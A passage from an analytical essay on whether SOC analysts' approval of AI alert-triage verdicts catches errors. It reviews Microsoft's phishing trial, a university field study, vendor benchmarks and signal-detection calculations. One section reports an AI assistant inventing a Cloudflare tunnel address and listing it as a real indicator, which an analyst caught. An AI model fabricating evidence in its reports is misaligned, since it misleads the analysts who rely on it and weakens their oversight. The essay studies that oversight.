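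The two cases differ in whether the analyst could realistically have rejected the verdict. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow and reverse staged actions, so that they can intervene as well as approve. For an analyst handling benign verdicts, the equivalent would be access to the underlying logs, enough time to read them, and no penalty for a slower queue. Sivesind warns that analysts whose employers penalise them for thorough checking will inevitably let errors through.

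### Closing benign verdicts without approval

Advocates of auto-closing agree that analysts accept almost every AI verdict, but they don't consider this a failure. If the AI is right about nearly every harmless alert, it is sensible for analysts to agree with it nearly every time. Overruling the AI improves the result only when the analyst knows better, and an analyst who spends a minute on each alert seldom will. At that pace, approving 1,000 benign verdicts takes nearly 17 hours, enough time for 50 to 100 full investigations.

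These advocates would therefore give analysts different work. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which analysts set the AI's policies and limits instead of approving every action. In alert triage, analysts might decide which detection rules produce alerts that can be closed automatically, investigate malicious and uncertain verdicts, and check a sample of closed alerts.

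Some of the Reddit posters already worked this way. One team let a language model assess noisy alerts with little potential for harm and asked a person to look only at the outliers. Another poster valued AI tools most for removing high-confidence false positives that were not worth an analyst's time. In all, 18 posts praised the tools for reducing false positives, although the study's picture of their reliability was otherwise bleak. Only five posts described letting AI handle whole classes of routine work from start to finish.

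Some researchers who warn about over-reliance support limited versions of the same idea. Tilbury and Flowerday's companion review, *Humans and Automation*, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for well-understood, less severe threats, with analysts overseeing anything ambiguous. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain ones. Both proposals reduce the number of approvals so that analysts can give the remaining ones proper attention.

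Closing an alert is less clearly low-risk and reversible. Reopening the ticket does not undo the theft of files that an intruder copied while it was closed. Even when the confidence score is high, the risk depends on what the alert would mean if it were real. Wrongly closing an alert about an unwanted browser extension may do little harm, but wrongly closing one about an administrator's account could let an intruder take over the company's network.

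Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 1% of alerts are real attacks, a system that calls every alert benign is 99% accurate and misses every attack. To justify auto-closing alerts, a vendor has to show how many real attacks its system marks as benign, and for which kinds of alert.

Auto-closing does produce a more accurate record than nominal review. A ticket marked as closed by AI shows that no analyst looked at it first. If the alert turns out to have been an attack, the company has to ask who decided that such alerts could close automatically. That person probably had more time to think than an analyst working through a queue.

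Some evidence suggests that security staff expect this change. According to Abnormal AI's *Human-Centered AI*, four in five analysts and three in four security leaders expect SOCs that run themselves to be standard before long. But Abnormal AI sells AI security products, and people who expect a change may not want it. Posters in the Reddit study overwhelmingly rejected the idea that SOCs were close to running themselves. Neither finding settles the narrower question of auto-closing benign alerts, which a team can do while still leaving investigations to people.

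### What 720 analysts preferred

Analysts may not like the mix of human and automated work that approval involves. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of handling a security incident. The analysts preferred to do the work entirely themselves or have it fully automated, and showed little desire for anything in between.

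The survey does not fit neatly with any of the three views. The preference for fully human work is consistent with the safeguard view that analysts trust their own judgement, but it does not support having them approve a machine's verdicts. The preference for full automation is consistent with closing benign alerts automatically, though the survey does not show that analysts would choose automation for the alerts that matter most. Supporters of the formality view could argue that people do a job badly when they dislike it, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

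The result also seems to conflict with the Reddit study, in which practitioners most often described AI as an aid to their own decisions. One possible explanation is that analysts and AI can share work in different ways. An analyst who asks a model to explain a strange log entry still runs the investigation, while one who approves a finished verdict is responsible for a decision they didn't investigate, and may find that job less appealing. Surveyed analysts might also have been thinking of older automation, which followed fixed rules and could not answer questions.

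Analysts' preferences do not show which arrangement catches more attacks. Tilbury and Flowerday themselves treat the dislike of mixed arrangements as an obstacle to necessary automation, and they advise employers to introduce it gradually. More than half of the respondents in the 2026 Prophet survey required human review of every verdict, so many analysts probably work under an arrangement they would not have chosen.

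### Where the views make different predictions

A low overturn rate fits all three views. Analysts may change few verdicts because they check carefully and find few errors, because they don't check, or because they rightly see no need to check. The catch rate can show whether the approval step is a working safeguard or a formality, but the choice between fixing a weak step and removing it also depends on how many wrong verdicts there are and how much damage they do.

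Malamas and Koutras, in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, note that there has been little research in security operations on how analysts decide when to trust or challenge automated recommendations. Few advocates of any view make numerical predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions:

| Question | Approval is a working safeguard | Approval is a formality | Benign verdicts should close without approval |
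|---|---|---|---|
| How often do analysts accept wrong verdicts? | Seldom, if they know the organisation and answer for the result | Often, even when a few minutes of checking would expose the error | Often, but an accurate model gives them few wrong verdicts to accept |
| Is accepting one a mistake? | Yes, because the analyst could have caught it | Yes, but the design of the job is mostly responsible | Usually not, because following a source that is nearly always right is a good policy |
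| What does time pressure do? | Queues grow and analysts escalate more, but they keep checking doubtful verdicts | Analysts keep up with the queue by checking less, so the catch rate falls | It shows that approvals are taking time from more useful work |
| What happens as models become more accurate? | Fewer errors reach analysts, who still catch a similar share | Analysts see fewer errors, check less and catch a smaller share | Approval prevents less and less, so more kinds of alert can close without it |

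## How often analysts accept wrong verdicts

Work logs do not record which AI verdicts were wrong, so the most direct way to count wrong acceptances is to mix deliberately false verdicts with true ones and see how many people approve them. Few researchers have tried this with security analysts. A 2025 trial at Microsoft appears to be the only one with published acceptance rates for both false "benign" and false "malicious" verdicts.

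### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then decide which ones are phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts doing this work with and without Microsoft's AI agent.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To make a wrong benign verdict, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on a phishing email and replaced the explanation with the one for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The trial included ten wrong benign verdicts and five wrong malicious ones, and none of the substituted explanations obviously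 contradicted the email.

The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails. For 23 of these, the agent's verdict was right: four were phishing and 19 were harmless. The other two were a phishing email with a false benign verdict and a harmless email with a false malicious verdict. Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
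- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its explanation. The five emails the agent called malicious came first, followed by the 20 it called harmless.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts, and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Every email had a folder containing screenshots, the message text, its links and any attachments. The analysts had to label each email malicious or not malicious, and could not go back. The Aware group also learned beforehand that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were right for the 25 emails they would see.

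Pay ranged from $35 for an ordinary honest effort to $85 for the top tenth of participants, based on combined speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points on a phishing email and one point on a harmless one, because missing an attack usually does more harm than raising a false alarm.

| Email and AI verdict | What the analyst did | With AI (Aware) | Without AI (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
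| Phishing, wrongly marked benign | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing, rightly marked malicious | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly marked benign | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |

The control group judged the same kinds of email but saw no verdicts. The two differences for benign verdicts were statistically significant, and the two for malicious verdicts were not.

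Each analyst saw one wrong verdict of each kind, so 46% is about 26 of the 56 people in the Aware group, and 17% is about 9 of the 52 in the control group. The control group missed the other phishing emails at about the same rate (18%), so the emails chosen for false benign verdicts were not unusually hard. The threefold increase in missed attacks that Antipov reported probably comes from this trial, since 46% is 2.7 times 17%, and if so, it is not separate evidence.

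The Aware group overturned 54% of the wrong benign verdicts and 46% of the wrong malicious ones, so its analysts often accepted wrong verdicts. They were not purely rubber-stamping, however, because they would then have accepted every verdict. They accepted 86% of the correct benign verdicts and 46% of the wrong benign ones, so many of them must have been looking at the emails.

The average Aware analyst changed about four of the 25 verdicts, but three of those four had been right. A manager who saw only the 17% overturn rate might think the review was working well. Rejecting good advice is common elsewhere too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected right advice from an AI more often than they followed wrong advice.

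Analysts with less than a year in the job found more of the phishing emails than more experienced analysts did, by 8 or 9 percentage points. Bono suggests that junior analysts have more practice because they spend more of their working day on reported emails.

### The claim about rubber-stamping

The paper's abstract reports that analysts with the agent were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The discussion section drops the word "malicious", so the claim seems to cover all of the agent's verdicts, but the evidence covers only the malicious ones. The Aware group accepted wrong malicious verdicts about as often as the control group made the same mistake unprompted, and spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group.

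For benign verdicts, where a mistake lets an attack through, the paper itself describes the Aware analysts as less diligent.

Microsoft's product normally closes benign verdicts automatically, but Bono had the Aware group review them. Bono concludes that this review has little benefit because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts who reviewed these verdicts caught 54% of the wrong ones, all of which auto-closing would have missed. Whether the review is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent is wrong.

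More than half of the Aware group accepted the agent's wrong verdict that harmless emails were malicious. This counts as a good result only because 48% of the control group called the same emails malicious without any AI. Those emails evidently looked suspicious, since the control group called only 35% of the other harmless emails malicious. For many analysts, the agent's wrong verdict may have matched their own first impression.

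The scoring may have contributed to this. A phishing email was worth four points and a harmless email one, which favored calling doubtful emails malicious, and the control group often did so. A malicious verdict therefore reinforced analysts' existing tendency, while a benign verdict countered it. Analysts in a working SOC, where nearly every alert is harmless, probably tend to call doubtful alerts benign. They might miss more attacks without AI than the control group did, in which case benign verdicts could add fewer misses.

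The sample is also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a wrong malicious verdict runs from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more. For a wrong benign verdict, it runs from 12 to 46 points more. The trial is good evidence that a wrong benign verdict makes analysts miss phishing emails. It is weaker evidence that wrong benign verdicts mislead analysts more than wrong malicious ones do, because the two intervals overlap.

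### Weaknesses in the trial's design

The Aware group always saw the benign verdicts last, while the control group saw its emails in random order. The phishing email with the false benign verdict came at position 15 or 16 on average for the Aware group and at position 13 for the control group. Tiredness is unlikely to explain much over a difference of two or three emails. The order might explain more, because four of the Aware group's first five emails were phishing but only one of the next 20 was. After a long run of harmless emails, an analyst may stop expecting phishing.

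The Blind group's results could show how much the order mattered, because that group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts. If the Blind group missed 17% of these phishing emails, the order made no difference, but if it missed 35%, the order would account for 18 of the 29 points between the Aware and control groups. The paper's method section describes a comparison with both groups, but its table of accuracy by verdict omits the Blind group. Bono does use the Blind group elsewhere to work out how much of the productivity gain came from sorting the queue.

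The order of the emails also affects the comparison between the two kinds of wrong verdict. Analysts saw the false malicious verdict among their first five emails, when they were fresh and had just seen several real attacks, and saw the false benign verdict later.

Another weakness is that the mistakes were artificial. The trial put false verdicts on emails that were easy enough for the agent to classify correctly. Real AI mistakes usually have a cause, such as an email that closely resembles a genuine invoice, and the same resemblance may fool the analyst. The explanations were also borrowed from other emails, so they had to be fairly general. A real explanation would refer to the email's own sender, links and wording, and would probably be more convincing. Analysts might therefore accept real wrong verdicts more often than these, although some real mistakes are obvious to a person and would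 be easier to catch.

The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate text file in the email's folder, and the paper does not report how many analysts opened that file. Some of the 26 or so who missed the phishing email may have relied on the verdict alone.

There is also a problem with the published times. The table gives the Aware group 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless email and 50.5 seconds for the "full corpus". The last figure cannot be an average, because an average cannot be larger than all of its parts. The numbers do fit if the unit is minutes and the last column is the total for 25 emails:

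- **Aware group:** 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50 minutes, against 50.5 in the table.
- **Control group:** 5 × 1.9 + 20 × 2.4 = 57.5 minutes, against 56.9 in the table.

So the table is probably mislabelled, and the analysts spent about two or three minutes on each email. That is long enough to check an email properly, which makes it more plausible that they were diligent. But the paper gives no separate times for the emails with false verdicts. Analysts who missed the phishing email may have only glanced at it, or may have read it closely and still been swayed by the verdict.

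Bono works for Microsoft, whose product the trial tested. The paper uses the 46% figure to argue that analysts need not see benign verdicts, which is how the product already works, so the figure supports the product's design even though it might look unfavorable to Microsoft. The analysis excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, and the paper reports that this did not change the overall findings.

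Finally, the analysts used the agent for one session and knew that about one in 20 benign verdicts would be wrong. They also had all the available evidence in one folder, whereas an analyst investigating a suspicious login may have to search several systems.

### A university SOC's live tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a field study by University of South Florida researchers of analysts using AI on real alerts. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university. They built an AI assistant that searches the logs, looks up internet addresses, identifies the device involved and drafts a report ending with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst can edit the draft, reject it or ask for more work before filing the final report and closing the ticket.

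Other analysts could use the assistant during the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts handled them, but three of the six handled 100 of them. All six had at least six months' experience in the SOC. They chose which alerts to give the assistant, so the tickets are not a random sample.

The analysts used all or part of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports. They agreed with its verdict on 67% of tickets and kept its recommendation on 69%. In 35 cases they filed the text almost word for word, and in 10 they wrote the report from scratch. Banstola and colleagues conclude that using the assistant's evidence and accepting its judgement are separate decisions.

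The overall agreement rate hides a large difference between kinds of verdict. The counts in the paper add up as follows:

| Assistant's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the 108 verdicts (33%), 34 of them toward benign. The other two changes raised uncertain verdicts to a more serious one. Analysts never changed a benign verdict.

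Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts changed to benign, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a computer inside a private network. The assistant treated these connections as unusual, but the analysts knew that university students often set them up for their own projects.

This supports the argument that analysts know things the AI cannot look up, but it also shows a limit of that knowledge. One of the tunnel alerts reproduced in the paper warns that a known group of attackers uses the same kind of address to control infected machines. A harmless explanation is likely because students often use tunnels, but an attacker's tunnel could look the same.

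In seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear mistake by the assistant. In that ticket, the alert linked to an example of password-stealing malware as background, and the assistant treated the example as something found on the university's computer. Either verdict was reasonable in the other six. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to pursue it.

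### What the 38 benign verdicts can and cannot show

The study did not independently check whether the drafts were correct, so it cannot show whether the analysts approved all 38 benign drafts after checking them or without reading them.

All 38 benign verdicts may well have been correct. The assistant could call a difficult alert uncertain, which would leave mostly easy cases among its benign verdicts. Analysts may also have given it alerts they expected it to handle well. Even if 1% of such verdicts were wrong, a set of 38 would have a 68% chance of containing no mistakes.

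The analysts' final verdicts cannot be treated as the correct answers, because the analysts had already seen the assistant's draft. Analysts also make mistakes without AI. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC reviewed six cases based on alerts from their own systems. They correctly judged whether the alert was a true or false alarm in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

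An analyst who reaches the right verdict without knowing why may find it hard to argue with an AI's fluent explanation of the wrong one. Moosmann and colleagues found that neither self-confidence nor expertise reflected how accurate an analyst's explanations were.

The Florida records do contain signs of checking. Analysts added screenshots to 51 tickets, and on 12 they filled in details the assistant's tools had failed to find. They had also refused to rely on the assistant's written evidence alone, and used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers had it attach a screenshot of each page it looked up.

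A screenshot lets an analyst confirm that a lookup happened and see what it returned, but it does not show which lookups the assistant left out, such as a search for the mail-forwarding rule in the accounts clerk's case.

On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analysts sent the assistant no further message after starting the investigation. They could have checked its work in other systems, so this does not prove that they accepted it unread.

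### The indicator that did not exist

In one tunnel case, the assistant made up a web address and listed it as a suspicious indicator. The address had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel, but it wasn't in the alert or in anything the assistant's tools had returned. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from.

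Banstola and colleagues take this catch as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant and did not trust the assistant blindly. They compared the assistant's drafts with its tool results and recorded no other fabrications, so there is no sign that any others got through.

But one case can't establish how often analysts catch wrong verdicts. The analyst could ask for the source of the false address because it was a specific claim about something suspicious, and a wrong benign verdict often contains no such claim to question.

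The analysts also had reasons to be careful that may not last, since the university had not officially approved the assistant and they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues note that trust might change if management formally adopted it. Over the last four weeks of the data, analysts used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets, and near the end one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

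An earlier test of the assistant adds little on this question. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, two researchers worked through eight tickets themselves, once by hand and once with AI. They measured how much time the AI saved, but did not include deliberately wrong verdicts to see whether they would catch them.

### A benchmark with no known wrong answers

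A larger experiment reported much better results for analysts who work with AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested 148 participants with and without an AI investigation tool from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI commissioned the study, according to its *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Dropzone AI's tool or ordinary security software. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

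Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the share of participants who correctly decided whether the alert needed further action:

| Alert | With Dropzone AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% |

These improvements are large, and because participants were randomly assigned, the tool probably caused them. But they do not show whether participants would have caught the tool's mistakes. Neither the Alliance's summaries nor the press coverage mentions any wrong AI output. The study covered, in its own words, investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If the AI was right about both alerts, a participant who copied its answer without reading the evidence would have received full marks.

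If the tool was right about the failed logins, the 15% of the AI group who got that alert wrong had misunderstood or rejected good advice rather than accepted a wrong verdict.

The groups with and without AI both rated their confidence at about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 4, although those without AI were wrong about a third of the time. Virtualization Review argues from the similar ratings that the AI improved results without giving users false assurance. But confidence ratings seem to be a poor guide to accuracy, so they cannot rule out over-reliance.

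### Smaller experiments

A small study of students offers slight evidence of wrong acceptance. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students in two focus groups, 10 of whom could use a language model. The model helped with easy questions. For example, 88% of the students with a model recognised that a legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of those without.

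On a hard question about which defence to choose, several students with a model picked the wrong answer. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the model's guidance was less useful there and warn that fluent answers can hide mistakes. They did not plant any wrong answers or report whether each student's answer matched the model's suggestion, so some of the mistakes may have been the students' own. The groups were very small, and their average ages differed by more than four years.

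How an AI presents its reasons may affect how often people accept them. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to triage 16 alerts using an AI's recommendations. Accuracy was 71% with a short written explanation and 82% with a confidence bar that users could expand to see the reasoning. Less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written explanations without questioning them.

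That is a concern because AI triage products commonly explain their verdicts in writing. But the study had no group working without AI, and it does not report accuracy separately for alerts where the recommendation was wrong, so a more accurate group may have caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed more of its correct recommendations. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the findings as preliminary because the sample was small.

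Malamas and Koutras ran the experiment closest in design to Microsoft's, planting misleading AI recommendations in a simulated alert queue. Some participants accepted the AI's advice more readily as the session went on and began to describe their decisions as "obvious". Others saw a wrong recommendation early, stayed suspicious, and often overrode the AI even when it was right. Participants, including some who had earlier been sceptical, were also more likely to accept confidently worded advice than hedged advice.

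These results suggest that a team's experience in its first days with an AI tool could affect how carefully it reviews later verdicts. But Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or what share of the misleading recommendations they accepted. Their description of the method is also hard to reconcile with their results. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the AI behaved identically each time, yet they compare people who met an early mistake with people who had a run of correct advice. Perhaps only some participants noticed the early mistake. If so, those participants may have been more careful from the start, and the mistake may not have caused the difference.

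## Whether accepting the verdict is a bias or sensible reliance

In Microsoft's trial, 46% of the analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict on a phishing email accepted it. But they knew that about 95% of the AI's benign verdicts were right. Relying on a source with that record can be good judgement even if it sometimes means missing an attack, so a wrong acceptance doesn't by itself prove that the analyst was biased or careless.

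### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 to calling operators complacent without first working out how much checking would have been best and showing that they did less. An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

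If one benign verdict in 20 is wrong and a thorough check takes ten minutes, a team spends 200 minutes on checks, on average, for each attack it finds. The checks are well worth that time for alerts about administrators' accounts, but not for alerts about unwanted browser extensions.

The software's design also affects the answer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models in which people seek information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. On that basis, an analyst is likely to open the mail log more often if it is one click away than if it is in another system with its own login.

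*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to set a standard for how much people should check an automated task while doing other flight-simulator tasks. In the model, the best amount of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly reliable fell short of that standard, which looks like complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

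Alert triage needs a different model because checking a verdict is useful only when the verdict is wrong. The best amount of checking therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the word "complacency" with risk perception and risk tolerance. An analyst who thinks the AI is never wrong has misjudged the risk, and telling them the error rate might help. Another may know the error rate and accept it, a choice the employer may disagree with even though the analyst has not overlooked anything.

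### Using the verdict to explain away the evidence

Moray and Inagaki's argument is about how often people check. It doesn't justify giving too little weight to what they find when they check, which is one of the failures of attention in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*.

The clerk's Jakarta login shows the difference. Suppose 19 in 20 benign verdicts on such logins are right, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. The analyst then opens the mail log and finds a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. If such a rule is 50 times as likely after a break-in as after an innocent login, the odds of an attack rise to 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

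Because the AI judged the login harmless, an analyst may decide that the clerk must have created the rule, and so treat the rule as only twice as likely after a break-in as after a harmless login. The analyst then puts the odds of a break-in at 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%, and approves the verdict. It was reasonable to start from the AI's verdict, but the analyst was wrong to use it again to dismiss the evidence against it.

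However, if the AI had already taken the rule into account, the analyst should not count it again at full weight. An explanation that lists what the AI examined helps an analyst tell which evidence is new.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, describes a person's judgements with two numbers. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that the two categories a person is trying to tell apart often overlap in appearance. For example, some phishing emails and ordinary emails look alike.

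- **Sensitivity**, written d′, measures how well a person tells attacks from harmless activity. A score of zero means they do no better than guessing.
- **Threshold**, written c, measures how suspicious something must look before they flag it. Zero is neutral, a negative number means they flag readily, and a positive number means they lean towards calling things benign.

A metal detector works the same way. Turning down the dial stops the alarm going off for belt buckles but also lets some knives through. The dial changes the threshold, while a better detector improves the sensitivity.

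An analyst who learns that an email is probably harmless should require stronger evidence before flagging it, which raises the threshold. Sensitivity falls if analysts stop reading the emails, because they can then no longer tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The threshold and sensitivity are therefore a partial test of whether analysts in the Microsoft trial relied on the AI sensibly.

The following calculations are not in Bono's paper, but they use its group averages. They compare only the emails that the AI called benign with the same kinds of email in the group without AI.

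| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails flagged | 35% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.28 | +0.49 |

These numbers come from converting each percentage to z, its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is z(attacks flagged) minus z(harmless flagged). For the analysts with AI, that is 0.10 − (−1.08) = 1.18. The threshold is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, or +0.49.

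On average, the analysts with AI were only slightly less sensitive, meaning able to tell phishing from ordinary email, than the others. But their threshold shifted strongly towards benign, so they wanted more evidence before contradicting a benign verdict. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the small fall in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the true fall could also be larger.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an unrelated task. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, and showed some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying the theme was present but had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

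Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but a researcher would have to know the best threshold for accepting a theme to tell whether it was one. The people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations may have moved the others closer to that threshold.

### Where the threshold should have been

Under the rule in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), an analyst should escalate an alert when the chance of an attack exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule only in simulations, without analysts.

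In Bono's trial, phishing emails were worth four times as many points as harmless ones, so the cutoff for rejecting a benign verdict was a 20% chance of phishing. A benign verdict that is right 95% of the time leaves a 5% chance, so the analyst should accept it unless something in the email raises that chance to 20%.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to define over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. If there are 19 harmless emails for every attack, and an attack is worth four points and a harmless email one, a person should call an email phishing only when its evidence is at least 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 times as likely in phishing as in harmless mail. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.18, the threshold is about +1.3.

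The analysts with AI had a threshold of only +0.49, so by the trial's own scoring they relied on the AI too little. With the same sensitivity and the threshold that would have scored the most points, they would have caught about 23% of the attacks and flagged about 3% of the harmless emails. A low catch rate can therefore result from good judgement when missed attacks carry a small penalty.

Their actual threshold would have been right if catching an attack were worth about 11 harmless emails. If catching one was worth more than that, they accepted benign verdicts too readily.

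These numbers can't show why the threshold moved. An analyst who sensibly asks for stronger evidence and one who gives half weight to everything that contradicts the AI can produce the same catch rate and false alarm rate. Telling them apart would require more detail on how each analyst reached a decision.

### What each arrangement scores

Take 20 emails that the AI called benign, of which 19 are harmless and one is an attack. Using Bono's points, three ways of handling them give these scores:

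- **Accept every verdict:** 19 points, all from the harmless emails.
- **Review with the verdict in view:** 19 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.54 = 18.5 points.
- **Review without the verdict:** 19 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.83 = 15.7 points.

The reviewing analysts lost slightly more by flagging harmless emails than they gained by catching attacks. Similar results occur with alarm systems. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that operators often rely on such systems too little, so the person and the system together perform worse than the system alone.

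But Bono chose the four-point value of an attack for the experiment, and the ranking changes as that value rises. Compared with accepting every verdict, reviewing with the verdict in view loses 2.66 points on the 19 harmless emails and gains 54% of the attack's value, so it does better once an attack is worth more than about 4.9 harmless emails. Hiding the verdict loses another 3.99 points on harmless emails and catches another 29% of attacks, so it does better than showing the verdict once an attack is worth more than about 13.8 harmless emails.

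| Value of catching the attack, in harmless emails | Accept every verdict | Review with the verdict | Review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **19.0** | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 19.0 | **21.7** | 20.7 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 27.1 | **29.0** |
| 50 | 19.0 | 43.3 | **53.9** |

Above about 73, flagging all 20 emails would score better still, because even the analysts without AI missed 17% of attacks.

The break-even points are rough estimates. Given the trial's margin of error for missed attacks, hiding the verdict could become worthwhile anywhere between about 9 and 33 harmless emails.

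### The case for and against auto-closing

The points don't include the analysts' time. The analysts with AI spent about 1.8 minutes on each email the AI called benign. Reading twenty of these emails takes 36 minutes and catches an average of 0.54 attacks, so each extra attack caught takes about 67 minutes of reading.

For every catch, the analysts wrongly flag about five harmless emails, which somebody has to investigate. If each takes 10 to 20 minutes, the time *SherAgent* reported for one high-severity alert, a catch takes roughly two to three hours of work in total. That time increases as wrong verdicts become rarer than one in 20.

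The case for auto-closing is that the same analysts could do more elsewhere. They spent about 14 minutes on the five emails that the AI called malicious and caught 3.5 attacks, or one every four minutes. In the other 36 minutes, they caught about half an attack. Bono estimates that analysts who read only the emails the AI calls malicious find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without AI, if the AI makes no mistakes. The advantage is still threefold when a fifth of the emails are malicious, the AI misses a fifth of those, and a fifth of its malicious verdicts are wrong.

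This argument depends on the team having better work waiting. A team with hundreds of uninvestigated alerts probably does, but one that has already dealt with every alert the AI judged malicious gains little from the 36 minutes it saves.

The case for keeping review is based on the same numbers. The analysts would catch about 70% of the phishing emails if benign verdicts were closed automatically, and about 81% if they reviewed those verdicts too. Whether the extra 11 percentage points justify the review depends on how much harm a missed email does.

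If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, catching one phishing email through review costs $120 to $180. If one missed phishing email in 100 leads to a $50,000 fraud, the average miss costs $500, and review is worth paying for. If only one in 1,000 does, the average miss costs $50, and auto-closing is cheaper. Bono concludes that auto-closing "strikes an optimal balance between productivity and protection", but the trial did not measure what a missed attack costs a company.

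### Hiding the verdict

When attacks are costly enough, the calculation favours having analysts judge the alert before seeing the AI's answer. The comparison is imperfect because the analysts without AI saw all 25 emails in random order. In a real SOC, an analyst who knows a queue contains only benign verdicts can guess the verdict even if the screen hides it, so the team would have to mix those alerts with others.

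Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a method that needs fewer people than a full second review. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. Berger and colleagues compared this with ordinary AI advice using over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The method was more accurate in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

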